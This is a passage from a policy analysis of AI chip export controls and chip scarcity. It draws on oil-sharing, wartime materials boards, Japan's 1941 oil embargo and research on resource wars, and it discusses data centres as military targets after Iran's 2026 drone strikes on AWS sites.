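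In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data storage, models, security and applications, and promises the chosen groups diplomatic support and access to federal finance. Like the diffusion rule, the programme is meant to steer buyers towards American technology, but it relies on better offers instead of limits.

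Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a group of countries that promise to cooperate on supply chains for AI, from minerals and chipmaking to energy and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel, Australia and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration. Taiwan took part in the first meeting but did not sign there. The declaration is not binding and does not oblige members to share chips in an emergency.

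Officials also considered new limits on volume. A draft described in 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* would have required advance approval for any order of more than 1,000 top chips, even one from an ally, and would have required large buyers to invest in American infrastructure. The diffusion rule had no such investment requirement, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The draft suggests that volume limits could return as a way to bargain for investment.

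### The licences of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule that formally ended the diffusion rule and its country groups. The new rule instead required licences to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the UAE, with an exception for companies that officials have already approved.

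American officials considered the five countries unusually likely to let chips or computing power reach China. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk said that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. He was less sure why Brazil was included, but mentioned its weak rules on disclosing who runs a company. The administration had been working on licences for Malaysia and Thailand since at least July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025). The Nvidia scandal therefore probably sped up the rule more than it caused it.

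The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to supply any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By comparison, the Institute for Progress estimated that the Singaporean company Megaspeed was renting about 86,000 chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, Business Today reports. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence. The limit does not apply to computing power used only for commercial recommendations, such as suggesting products to shoppers.

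Companies headquartered in the United States can still send chips to their own data centres in the five countries if they report the shipments each month. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes this as a two-tier system in which local operators need licences but Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. An adviser told CNA in *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects will also need licences if they want their own chips. Renting from an American company became the easiest option for them, as it did for the Poles in the earlier example.

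Singapore had signed the Pax Silica declaration only 11 months earlier, but membership did not protect it. Its government offered to help American officials inspect companies there, and Malaysia said it would comply. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the rule would reduce Malaysia's economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The political damage could be greater. Greg Poling of CSIS described Washington's message to buyers of American chips as "you can’t have Chinese customers, period" in an interview with Okun and Viterale for *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*.

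### Why these limits would not share out a shortage

The diffusion rule's caps were upper limits, so a country with a cap of 50,000 chips was not guaranteed any. Nvidia could have sold its entire supply to American companies without breaking the rule. Officials also gave India, with more than 1.4 billion people, the same cap as Malta, with fewer than 600,000. Equal caps make sense if the aim is to stop any country in the middle group from hosting a frontier training cluster without American approval, but not if the aim is to divide chips according to need.

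The criteria for the November licences do not include need. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what officials must weigh: American security and foreign policy, the quality of a country's export controls, and its cooperation on enforcement. The January 2026 rule on the H200 did address scarcity, but only to protect buyers in the United States.

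Washington could still use the same legal tools to ration chips. If it refused all licences beyond a fixed number per country and told Nvidia to fill the orders it had licensed, each country's cap would become its share of the supply. Officials could count different types of chips in a common unit, total processing performance (TPP), and the diffusion rule included a public dashboard to track how much TPP they had licensed for each country. But the United States alone would decide the shares, and its allies have usually wanted a say when pooling scarce goods.

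### How allies agreed to share oil

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands because both supported Israel. Other European governments were reluctant to share their oil openly with the Dutch because they feared being embargoed too. International oil companies spread the loss anyway by sending more non-Arab oil to the two countries. Governments did not want to depend on the companies again, so in November 1974 sixteen governments signed an agreement creating the International Energy Agency (IEA).

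Each member had to hold emergency reserves, at first equal to 60 days of net oil imports and later 90. It also had to prepare measures to reduce consumption, such as speed limits or fuel rationing. If the group lost at least 7 per cent of its normal oil supply, every member had to cut consumption by 7 per cent. If the loss reached 12 per cent, the cut rose to 10 per cent. If the agency's staff found that a threshold had been reached, the system would start unless a large majority of members voted to stop it. A single member that lost more than 7 per cent of its supply could also ask for help, but it had to bear the first 7 per cent of the loss itself.

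The agreement then divided the available oil in four steps:

1. Each member's permitted consumption was its normal consumption minus the required cut.
2. The group's shortfall was the difference between total permitted consumption and the oil actually available.
3. Each member covered part of that shortfall from its reserves, in proportion to the reserves it was obliged to hold.
4. A member's supply right was its permitted consumption minus what it had to take from reserves. If it had more oil than that, it owed the difference to members that had less.

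"Normal" meant average consumption over the four quarters before the latest one, which allowed time to collect the figures. Governments relied on oil companies to redirect tankers, and the United States gave the companies some protection from antitrust law so that they could coordinate.

### Why the members hardly used it

In the five decades after 1974, the members never activated the formula for the whole group. Iran's revolution reduced world oil supplies in 1979, but the group's loss stayed below 7 per cent. Prices still more than doubled, largely because companies and governments rushed to fill their storage tanks. Sweden asked for help under the rule for single members, and the agency dealt with its shortage informally.

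The threshold was measured in barrels, so the system could not respond to a crisis that was mainly about price. In 1984 the members agreed to release reserves together in smaller disruptions, with no formula for dividing the oil. They did this five times between 1991 and 2022, after events such as Hurricane Katrina and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Selling oil from reserves was politically much easier than ordering a company to send a tanker to another country. The formula may still have been useful as a threat or a reassurance, but it is hard to argue that it achieved much when nobody had to obey it.

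A 7 per cent threshold would work even less well for AI chips, because deliveries have been growing about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, the deliveries expected in the current quarter are more than twice the four-quarter average that the IEA would use as its baseline. More than half of them could disappear before the total fell 7 per cent below that average. The 2026 shortage would not have triggered the system, since deliveries were still rising.

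### Sharing metals in 1942 and 1951

President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill created the Combined Raw Materials Board in January 1942, as Japan was overrunning the countries that grew most of the world's rubber and mined much of its tin. The board had one American and one British member, who recommended how to divide scarce materials. They could not order anyone to comply, but both governments already controlled their own industries and usually did what the board advised. The two countries also needed each other's resources, since Britain could supply rubber from Ceylon and tin from Nigeria, while the United States had most of the factories.

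The International Materials Conference of 1951 had many more members. The Korean War had set off a scramble for metals, which American stockpiling made worse. The United States, Britain and France invited other producing and consuming countries to join committees for materials such as copper, nickel, tungsten and sulphur. For the scarcest materials, the committees recommended how much each country should get each quarter, starting from its past use and adjusting for defence and other essential needs. Participation was voluntary, and the conference closed in 1953 after the shortages eased.

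The metals committees had an advantage over the IEA because the main producers were members. The oil exporters were outside the IEA's 1974 agreement, so its members could only divide the oil that reached them. A chip-sharing group could include Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, which together control most of the supply chain. But members also need a way to make their own companies comply, as the 1942 board showed.

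### The oil formula with three countries and AI chips

Suppose three invented allies, Arvia, Belland and Corrin, normally receive a million AI chips a quarter between them. Arvia designs nearly all the chips, Belland makes their memory, and Corrin makes none of the parts. Arvia and Belland each complete 100,000 chips a quarter at home and import the rest, and Corrin imports all of its chips. Assume for now that each has a reserve equal to one quarter's imports, which is 600,000 chips for Arvia and 100,000 each for Belland and Corrin.

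An accident then reduces supply to 740,000 chips for the quarter. Because the group has lost more than 12 per cent, each country must cut its use by 10 per cent.

| Thousands of chips per quarter | Arvia | Belland | Corrin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted use after a 10 per cent cut | 630 | 180 | 90 | 900 |
| To take from reserves | 120 | 20 | 20 | 160 |
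| Supply right | 510 | 160 | 70 | 740 |
| Chips it actually has | 600 | 110 | 30 | 740 |
| Must give up (−) or receive (+) | −90 | +50 | +40 | 0 |

Arvia has more chips than its share because its companies ordered first and paid more, so it has to give 50,000 to Belland and 40,000 to Corrin. By drawing on their reserves, all three countries can then use 90 per cent of the chips they normally would, and the reserves would last five quarters.

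But no government is known to hold such reserves. Without them, Arvia is left with 73 per cent of its normal supply, Belland with 80 per cent and Corrin with 70 per cent. Corrin does worst because the formula assumes that a country that imports everything has larger reserves for its size.

The formula gives an absurd result when supply almost stops. If only 100,000 chips arrive, the shortfall is 800,000, and the three countries must take all of it from reserves. Arvia's supply right falls to 30,000 and Belland's to 80,000. Corrin's falls to minus 10,000, so it would have to hand over 10,000 chips it does not have. Under the oil agreement, members were expected to decide on further measures once they had used half of their reserves, but countries without reserves would have to start negotiating on the first day.

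### What counts as normal need

The example also assumes that everyone accepts 700,000, 200,000 and 100,000 as normal. These could be the chips each country had ordered for the quarter. Suppose that a year earlier they had received only 350,000, 60,000 and 10,000, because Corrin was just starting to build data centres. Corrin would get 74,000 of the 740,000 chips if the group divided them in proportion to current orders, but fewer than 18,000 if it used last year's deliveries. Arvia would prefer last year's figures. Corrin would prefer orders, which it could inflate next time, or population, which COVAX used for its first vaccine deliveries.

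Even counting past deliveries would be difficult. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but used only about 1 per cent of its chips, because most of the chips recorded as sales there go straight to other countries. A formula based on sales records would therefore give Singapore a far larger share than it uses, while one based on where chips are running would credit Malaysia with data centres that mostly serve Western companies.

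An equal percentage cut would also hurt Corrin more than Arvia, because Arvia has the largest installed stock of chips and could manage much more easily without new ones. Arvia might reply that its labs were training models that all three countries relied on.

### When one member controls the designs

Under the formula, Arvia would owe the other members 90,000 chips, and they would have little power to make it deliver them. The United States would be in a similar position, but it would also have some control over other members' chips. Under a rule that Washington kept in November 2026, many foreign-made AI chips remain subject to American export law even after a foreign company builds them into a server. Washington could therefore refuse to send its own chips and also block a transfer between two other members. No member of the IEA had comparable control over the oil in other members' tankers.

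Some allies could bargain. Belland could refuse to ship memory until Arvia handed over its chips, and Arvia would probably agree, since it could not make new chips without the memory. Corrin, like the countries that waited for Indian vaccines, has nothing to withhold. It might do better to offer Arvia something it wants before a crisis, such as electricity and land for data centres, in return for a guaranteed share of the chips in them.

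The allies could also replace the missing reserve with computing time. If Arvia had three million chips running, lending 40,000 of them, or 1.3 per cent, would cover what Belland and Corrin were supposed to take from reserves in the milder crisis. Nobody would have to store chips that were going out of date. Arvia could begin lending within days by giving foreign users access to its cloud, though Belland and Corrin might want some of the chips in their own countries in case Arvia cut them off.

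## Japan's oil in 1941 and the research on scarcity and war

The disputes over rare earths and Nexperia ended in truces, but an earlier American attempt to use oil as leverage over Japan ended in war. On 26 July 1941 President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and within weeks Japan could no longer buy American oil. On 7 December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. Historians still argue about how much the loss of oil had to do with the attack. Economists and political scientists have also studied whether scarcity makes countries more likely to fight.

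### How Japan lost its oil

According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), a study for the US Army War College, Japan imported 90 per cent of its oil and got 75 to 80 per cent of those imports from the United States. The only other convenient supplier was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, which produced 3 per cent of the world's oil. Japan's oil consumption rose from about 21 million barrels in 1931 to more than 32 million in 1941, according to CIMSEC, a think tank on naval affairs.

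Japan invaded China in 1937, but the United States did not restrict exports in response until 1940. That year it stopped selling Japan aviation fuel, scrap iron and steel, and in January 1941 it added copper. Roosevelt still allowed most oil exports because he thought a complete ban would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. Charles Yost, a State Department official, had proposed the much milder measure of limiting diesel exports to pre-war quantities.

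In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, from which they could reach both British Malaya and the Dutch oilfields. Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's assets in the United States, so Japan needed American permission for every purchase. He planned to keep some oil flowing and tighten the restrictions now and then. But Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau at the Treasury wanted a full embargo, and their departments refused all the licences and payment permits. When Roosevelt learned in August that shipments had stopped, he did not restart them.

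Other accounts make the embargo look more deliberate. The Japanese official archive JACAR records that Washington announced a ban on oil exports to "aggressor countries" on 1 August. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was purposeful and followed from an American policy towards Japan that began soon after the First World War. Washington may well have deliberately kept Japan dependent without planning to cut it off that summer. Whether the cutoff was planned hardly mattered in Tokyo, because Britain and the Netherlands had frozen Japanese assets too, and Japan had lost between half and three quarters of its foreign trade.

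### The debate in Tokyo

Japan had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, or about 48 to 64 million barrels at the 1941 rate. A major military campaign would use it up sooner. *American Opinion Reacts To Bombing Of Gunboat*, a newspaper report from 1 August, says the government's fuel bureau expected the stocks to last "for some time" but thought Japan would have to act with great determination if supplies stopped.

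Officials disagreed about when the oil would run out. In September the head of the planning board, Teiichi Suzuki, warned that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. In November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, thought the armed forces had enough for two years. On either estimate, Japan would be weaker the longer it waited.

Japan's navy was also about to fall further behind the American navy. In late 1941 it had 70 per cent of the American tonnage. Japanese planners expected this to drop to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944, because Congress had funded a huge shipbuilding programme. Japan would have lost ground at sea even with all the oil it wanted.

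Washington would restore trade only if Japan left its alliance with Germany and withdrew from Indochina and China. Japan's leaders considered this a surrender of their empire. Their other options were to wait and hope for better terms before the fuel ran out, or to seize the Dutch oilfields. After months of discussion, they decided in early November to go to war if diplomacy had not succeeded by the end of the month.

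Few of Japan's leaders expected to win a long war. Admiral Yamamoto, who championed the Pearl Harbor attack, had said that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year" but had no confidence after that. They planned to capture Southeast Asia and the western Pacific quickly and make them so hard to retake that the Americans would settle. The Pearl Harbor attack was meant to keep the American fleet away for six months while Japan took the oil.

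Japan could have attacked only the British and Dutch colonies. Its navy assumed that the United States would join the war anyway, but Record thinks Japanese leaders overlooked how hard Roosevelt would have found it to persuade Congress to fight for European colonies. In August the House had extended conscription by a single vote. If Record is right, Japan's fear of running out of time led it to start a larger war than it needed.

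### Why the two sides could not make a deal

War harmed both countries far more than a compromise would have, yet they did not reach one. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon listed commitment problems among the main reasons rational governments fight. A commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer a deal to war, but one cannot trust the other to keep it after the balance of power changes. A country that expects to lose power has a closing window, a limited time in which it can still fight with a reasonable chance of winning.

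Suppose, with invented numbers, that Japan and the United States are disputing territory and trade worth 100 points. Twenty points come in the first period and 80 in the second, which covers all later years. If they fight in the first period, Japan has a 40 per cent chance of winning everything, but by the second its chance falls to 10 per cent. A war takes 10 points from each side whenever it happens.

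| Outcome | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 30 | 50 |
| A deal both would prefer | 35 | 65 |
| The most Japan can count on without war | 20 | 80 |

War now is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 points to Japan and 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the United States. A deal that gave Japan 35 and the United States 65 would be better for both. But only 20 points are available in the first period, so the United States would have to hand over the other 15 later. By then, a war would be worth 0.1 × 80 − 10 = −2 points to Japan, so Japan could no longer threaten to fight, and the United States would have no reason to hand over the 15 points. Japan therefore attacks, because war is worth 30 points and it can be sure of only 20 from a deal.

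The shift in power causes the problem. If Japan still had a 40 per cent chance of winning in the second period, going to war then would be worth 0.4 × 80 − 10 = 22 points, and Japan could expect at least that much from a later bargain. The United States would need to give it only 8 more points at the start to make peace worth as much to Japan as war.

Japan's leaders reasoned in much the same way. A paper prepared for their September conference predicted that if Japan made concessions, the United States would strengthen its forces and then "demand more and more". Late in 1941 the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, proposed that Japan leave southern Indochina and the United States end the embargo, restoring the situation before July. The heads of the American army and navy liked the idea because they wanted more time to prepare, which also gave Tokyo a good reason to distrust it.

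The Americans faced a commitment problem too, since Japan could have refilled its tanks and attacked anyway. Selling Japan several years' supply in advance would have made an American promise of oil believable, but it would also have fuelled the fleet that the United States was trying to stop.

### Whether the embargo caused the war

The political scientist Bruce Russett argued that Japan would not have attacked if there had been no embargo on strategic materials. The historian John Toland blamed Washington's demand over China, a country he did not consider a vital American interest. On this view, the United States could have kept Japan out of Southeast Asia by offering it oil and accepting some of its conquests.

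Record agrees that American policy provoked the attack, but considers Japanese aggression in East Asia the root cause. Japan had been fighting in China for four years. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, its leaders approved the move into southern Indochina and accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The embargo came later, so it can't explain that decision. Those who blame the embargo for the war can answer that earlier sanctions were already hurting Japan and that its leaders feared an oil ban was next, but they feared a ban largely because they were planning more conquests.

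The embargo explains when the war began better than it explains why Japan and the United States were in conflict. With a partial oil supply, Japan might have waited until 1942. By then it would have been clear that Germany had not defeated the Soviet Union quickly, and Japan might have decided not to attack. It might also have attacked anyway, because its navy would have been falling further behind the American navy. Roosevelt originally planned to let Japan keep buying some oil, which could have delayed the war, but his officials cut off the supply.

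### Expected trade

Economists and liberal thinkers have long argued that trade discourages war because both sides would lose the trade. Realists in international relations reply that dependence on trade makes a country feel vulnerable and may drive it to seize what it needs. The political scientist Dale Copeland combined the two arguments in his trade-expectations theory, which holds that dependence encourages peace when leaders expect trade to continue and war when they expect to lose it.

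In a simplified version, suppose a country gains 10 points from trade and would lose 20 if trade stopped. If its leaders see a 90 per cent chance that trade will continue, peace is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points. If they see a 30 per cent chance, peace is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11 points. The country may trade the same amount in both cases, so an observer could not detect the danger from current trade figures.

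In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland tested the theory on forty episodes in great-power politics between 1790 and 1991, mainly by studying what leaders said and wrote. He concluded that commercial expectations mattered in most of them, including Japan's decision in 1941. The theory fits the debate in Tokyo well. But leaders who plan a conquest have good reason to expect sanctions, so their pessimism about trade may result from their plans, as it partly did in Japan.

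### When scarcity makes a resource worth seizing

*A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars*, by Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, models a country that buys a finite resource. Each year the country can keep buying, or build up its army and invade the seller. An invasion captures part of the remaining resource and destroys the rest.

The result depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the quantity sold falls by half, the price rises fourfold and total spending doubles. With an elasticity of 2, the price rises by only about 41 per cent and total spending falls by 29 per cent. When the elasticity is below 1, the remaining stock becomes more valuable as it shrinks, which gives the buyer a growing reason to invade. Estimates for oil are between 0.01 and 0.1 in the short run and still below 1 in the long run.

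Competition among companies in the selling country raises the risk of war because no company considers how its own sales affect that risk. If they expect an invasion, they extract faster to sell before they lose the resource, which makes it scarcer and brings the invasion closer. The seller's government can slow this down by controlling extraction. But it can't commit to fair future prices, so the buyer arms every year to keep its bargaining power. Fighting once can then look cheaper to the buyer than arming forever, and preventing war may take larger concessions than the seller is willing to make.

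The economists illustrate their theory of incentives with historical examples but do not test it statistically. One example is the War of the Pacific, in which Chile fought Bolivia and Peru from 1879 over deposits of nitrates and guano, which farmers valued as fertiliser. They also assume that the buyer has no substitute for the resource, and acknowledge that an alternative technology, such as nuclear power in place of oil, would change the incentives from the start.

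### What the data on oil and war show

In *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars*, Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2013) tested whether countries fight more when oil is within easy reach. They studied 606 pairs of countries between 1946 and 2008 that shared a border or had no more than 400 miles of water between them. For each pair, they measured how close each country's nearest oilfields were to the other country. Their measure of conflict included clashes and blockades as well as full wars.

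When only one country in a pair had oil and the field was very near their shared border, conflict was three to four times as likely as between countries with no oil. When the field was far from the border, conflict was not significantly more likely. This is good evidence that the chance to capture oil makes conflict more likely, because distant oil can pay for weapons just as well. The result also held for oil discovered after the border was set, so it doesn't simply reflect past winners drawing borders around oilfields.

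The researchers accounted for the possibility that some countries are more warlike than others. When they also accounted for lasting hostility between particular pairs of countries, most of the effects stayed in the same direction but were no longer statistically significant. They couldn't draw a firm conclusion because too few borders had moved and too few relevant oilfields had been discovered. Some of the effect could therefore be due to old quarrels between neighbours that happen to have oil near their border.

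Jeff Colgan, another political scientist, studied how oil affects the country that has it. Using data from 1945 to 2001, he found that countries earning at least a tenth of their national income from oil exports got into military disputes about 50 per cent more often than others. Much of the difference came from countries with revolutionary governments, such as Libya under Muammar Gaddafi. Revolutions tend to bring risk-taking leaders to power, and oil money helps those leaders survive a failed war. Caselli and colleagues found that oil-rich countries were less likely to attack, but they compared only neighbours, and Colgan's oil states also had disputes with distant countries.

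In *The Oil Wars Myth*, Meierding reviews a century of conflicts between states and finds none that a country launched mainly to take another's oil. An attacker has to pay for the invasion and occupation, risks foreign retaliation, and needs oil companies willing to work in the territory. By her count, states have fought fewer than twenty minor clashes over oil. The larger campaigns to capture it, including Japan's, came during wars that had begun for other reasons, after leaders had tried other ways to get oil.

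These findings conflict less than they seem to. Full-scale wars make up only 0.4 per cent of the observations in Caselli and colleagues' data, and lesser uses of force 5.2 per cent. Oil near a border could make small clashes much more common without causing many wars. Meierding's standard is also hard to meet, because leaders nearly always have several motives. Japan's attack would hardly count as a war for oil by that standard, yet it is hard to imagine Japan attacking in December 1941 if it had had plenty of oil.

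### Scarcity and civil conflict

Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian political scientist, argued in the 1990s that shortages of farmland, fresh water and forests mostly cause violence inside countries. People who lose their livelihoods move, compete with other groups and turn against weak governments. He thought such shortages rarely led to wars between states, and countries have in fact signed many treaties to share rivers. He considered oil more dangerous because a state can turn it into military power more directly.

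Homer-Dixon's evidence came from detailed case studies. The Norwegian researcher Nils Petter Gleditsch objected that Homer-Dixon had chosen places with both scarcity and violence, so he could not know how often scarcity did not lead to violence. Wenche Hauge and Tanja Ellingsen tried to settle the question with data on countries between 1980 and 1992. They found more civil conflict where land was degraded or water was scarce, although poverty and political instability mattered more. In 2008 Ole Magnus Theisen could not reproduce their results and found that poverty and weak institutions predicted conflict more reliably.

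A shortage of AI chips would not take away anyone's farmland or drinking water, so this debate has little direct bearing on it. Gleditsch's criticism is still useful, since people also study Japan in 1941 because it ended in war. The 2010 rare-earth dispute and the long American restrictions on chips for China have not led to war.

### Why chips are harder to seize

A country may go after a rival's resource to use it (seizure) or to keep the rival from using it (denial). Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies to seize their oil. Its engineers repaired the damaged oilfields, but American submarines later sank so many tankers that hardly any of the oil was reaching Japan by early 1945.

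Chips would be much less worth seizing than oil. An oilfield can produce for decades, but a captured data centre doesn't produce any chips. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year and the new owner couldn't get replacements, 73 per cent would be left after three years. A captured fab could in principle make more, but it would need Dutch machines, foreign materials and thousands of experienced engineers, many of whom might leave or refuse to work.

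A halt in supply would make existing chips more valuable, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. If the halt left the world with 40 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had, and the elasticity were again 0.5, the price of compute would rise by a factor of 6.25. The remaining compute would then be worth 2.5 times as much as the whole planned stock would have been. But a conqueror who could keep only a tenth of the remaining compute running would gain a quarter of the planned stock's value.

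The statistics on oil near borders could therefore mislead people about Taiwan, where TSMC's main fabs are close to the Chinese coast. Oil near a border raises the risk of war because an army can capture it and sell what it produces. Captured fabs would be useful only if they still worked and engineers were willing to run them. Keeping chips from a rival requires neither, so a government that feared a rival's AI project might prefer to destroy chips, even ones it could never use.

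### Whether chips could create a closing window

The fear of being cut off and overtaken applies to chips better than the hope of seizing supplies does. But Japan faced a date when its ships would run out of fuel. A country that lost its chip supply would face no such deadline, because its data centres could keep running. It would fall behind only if its rival kept adding chips.

An export ban aimed at China could therefore create a closing window more easily than a general halt could. Suppose again that the United States has 72 units of compute and China has 10, or 14 per cent as much. If American compute grows 2.6-fold in a year while China can add only about 4 units of Huawei chips, China will have 7 per cent as much. Its relative compute would halve in one year, whereas Japan's planners expected their navy to take about two and a half years to lose half its relative strength.

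If production in Taiwan stopped for everyone, both countries would at first keep roughly the share they had, so neither would have much reason to attack for fear of being overtaken. That would change if one of them got its own fabs working first, because the other could then expect to fall further behind every month. The months before a new fab opened might therefore be more dangerous than the first months of the halt.

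But nobody knows how much compute matters for military power. Japanese admirals could compare fleets by counting ships, whereas a government with half its rival's compute might have nearly equivalent weapons or be hopelessly behind. This uncertainty may calm leaders who doubt that AI will decide a war, but those who expect one side to build a decisive system soon may think they are running out of time to act, even if they aren't.

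Washington could ease China's fear by selling it enough chips to hold its share steady. At the recent pace of growth, China would have to go from 10 units to 26 within a year. That would take about 3.2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.4 million if Huawei supplied the rest. The Institute for Progress estimated that the January 2026 rule on the H200 allowed at most one million. The sales would also have to continue every year. Beijing has seen Washington ban the H200, allow it and then tighten the rules on renting chips abroad, so it would have little more reason to rely on a promise of chips than Tokyo had to rely on one of oil.

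## Data centres and chip factories as targets

A government that could not benefit from capturing a rival's chips might still want to destroy them. Iran attacked American-owned data centres in March 2026, though not because chips were scarce. If chip supplies stopped, the damage from such an attack would last longer, because the victim could not buy replacements. But the attacker could not replace its own chips either, so it would have more to fear from retaliation.

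### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones. Debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. Nobody had used physical weapons against a public cloud provider before. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the three sites went offline, which disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region.

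RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the Emirati sites, because its strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target. Afterwards, an Iranian news agency published the Revolutionary Guard's list of "legitimate targets", which included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. It is less clear whether Iran meant to hit the site in Bahrain. Another Iranian agency said Iran hit it on purpose, to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work, but Iran had an obvious reason to present a lucky hit as planned.

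The American military uses AWS and reportedly ran Claude on it for intelligence work during the war. But RUSI thinks Iran almost certainly didn't know whether these particular data centres did any military work, and it is still unclear whether the strikes interrupted any. Iran had other reasons to attack them. The strikes damaged the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, imposed costs on American companies and made ordinary people feel the war. None of these motives depends on a shortage of chips. The strikes are good evidence that a state at war will attack data centres, but they don't show that scarcity makes such attacks more likely.

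AWS advised its customers to move their work to data centres outside the conflict area. This works when other data centres have room, but during a halt in chip supply, a customer that had lost its AI chips might find every other cluster full.

### How long the damage would last

Suppose a country has 100 chips and expects its stock to double every seven months, the average rate at which the world's stock grew in the years after 2022. An attack then destroys 50 chips. If factories continue delivering as planned, 100 new chips arrive over the next seven months, so the country has 150 chips instead of 200, or 75 per cent of its planned stock. After fourteen months it has 350 instead of 400, or 87.5 per cent. In general, a country that loses a share *L* of its chips is still missing a share *L*/2^(*t*/7) of its planned stock after *t* months.

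The delay also shrinks. On the day of the attack, the country falls back to the number of chips it had seven months earlier. Seven months later, it is only about three months behind its plan. At the slower pace of growth in 2026, it would take nine months to reach 75 per cent of the planned number of chips and eighteen months to reach 87.5 per cent.

If no new chips are arriving, the country stays at 50 per cent until the halt ends. An attack that would normally give a rival a few extra months could then give it years.

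These figures leave out the buildings and power connections that an attack would also destroy. Rebuilding them would slow the recovery even if chips were plentiful. The figures also leave out a government's ability to reallocate its remaining chips. Suppose again that the United States has 72 of the world's 100 units of compute, 22 of them serving advertisers and other users, and that an attack destroys all 10 units belonging to the leading lab. Washington could replace them from the 22. An attacker would have to destroy 32 units, or 44 per cent of the American total, before Washington had to take chips from another lab to fully restore the leading lab's compute.

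### What retaliation would cost the attacker

An attack that destroys half of a rival's chips will leave the rival missing an average of 19 per cent of its planned stock over the next two years if deliveries continue, and 50 per cent if they have stopped. Suppose the attacker gains one point for each percentage point its rival is missing, loses one for each percentage point it is missing itself after retaliation, and loses another 20 for its other losses from fighting. All these values are invented.

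| Share of the attacker's chips that retaliation destroys | Result if deliveries continue | Result in a two-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | −5 | +20 |
| 50 per cent | −20 | −20 |
| 70 per cent | −28 | −40 |

The halt multiplies the damage an attacker does and suffers by about 2.6, while the other losses from fighting stay the same. This encourages an attack only by a country that expects to destroy a larger share of its rival's chips than it loses of its own, and gives a country that expects the reverse more reason to hold back. For two nuclear powers, the other losses could be so far above 20 points that no advantage in chips would justify an attack.

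The side with fewer chips should fear an exchange in which both lose the same number, because the other side's relative lead would grow. The United States has 72 units to China's 10, a lead of about seven to one. If each country destroyed five of the other's units, the United States would have 67 and China 5, a lead of more than thirteen to one. If each instead destroyed half of the other's stock, the lead would still be about seven to one.

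A country with working factories can also replace chips it loses, while a rival without them cannot. Suppose China could still add four units of Huawei chips in a year. Without any attacks, that would cut the American lead to about five to one. If each side destroyed half of the other's chips at the start, China would have 9 units after a year and the United States 36, a lead of four to one. A war with the United States would therefore improve China's position only slightly, and even that assumes the Americans would spare Huawei's factories.

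The United States could also cut off China's access to rented compute without attacking anything. China can withhold minerals, but that does not shut down American clusters that are already running. To do that, China would have to use sabotage or force.

An attack on an American-owned data centre in the Gulf is less likely to start a general war than one in Virginia. The planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi would be the largest AI facility outside the United States, according to Kahn. Putting so many chips there would give an enemy a valuable target it could hit without attacking American territory.

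Countries with few AI chips have the least to fear from retaliation against data centres. American rules had long barred Iran from buying advanced AI chips, so it probably had few to lose. A halt in chip supplies would make the chips in the Gulf more valuable targets, but a country like Iran would have little more to protect than before. It could still fear other kinds of retaliation, but mutual dependence on chips would do little to restrain it.

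### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In early 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that governments use the threat of sabotage to prevent a race to superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

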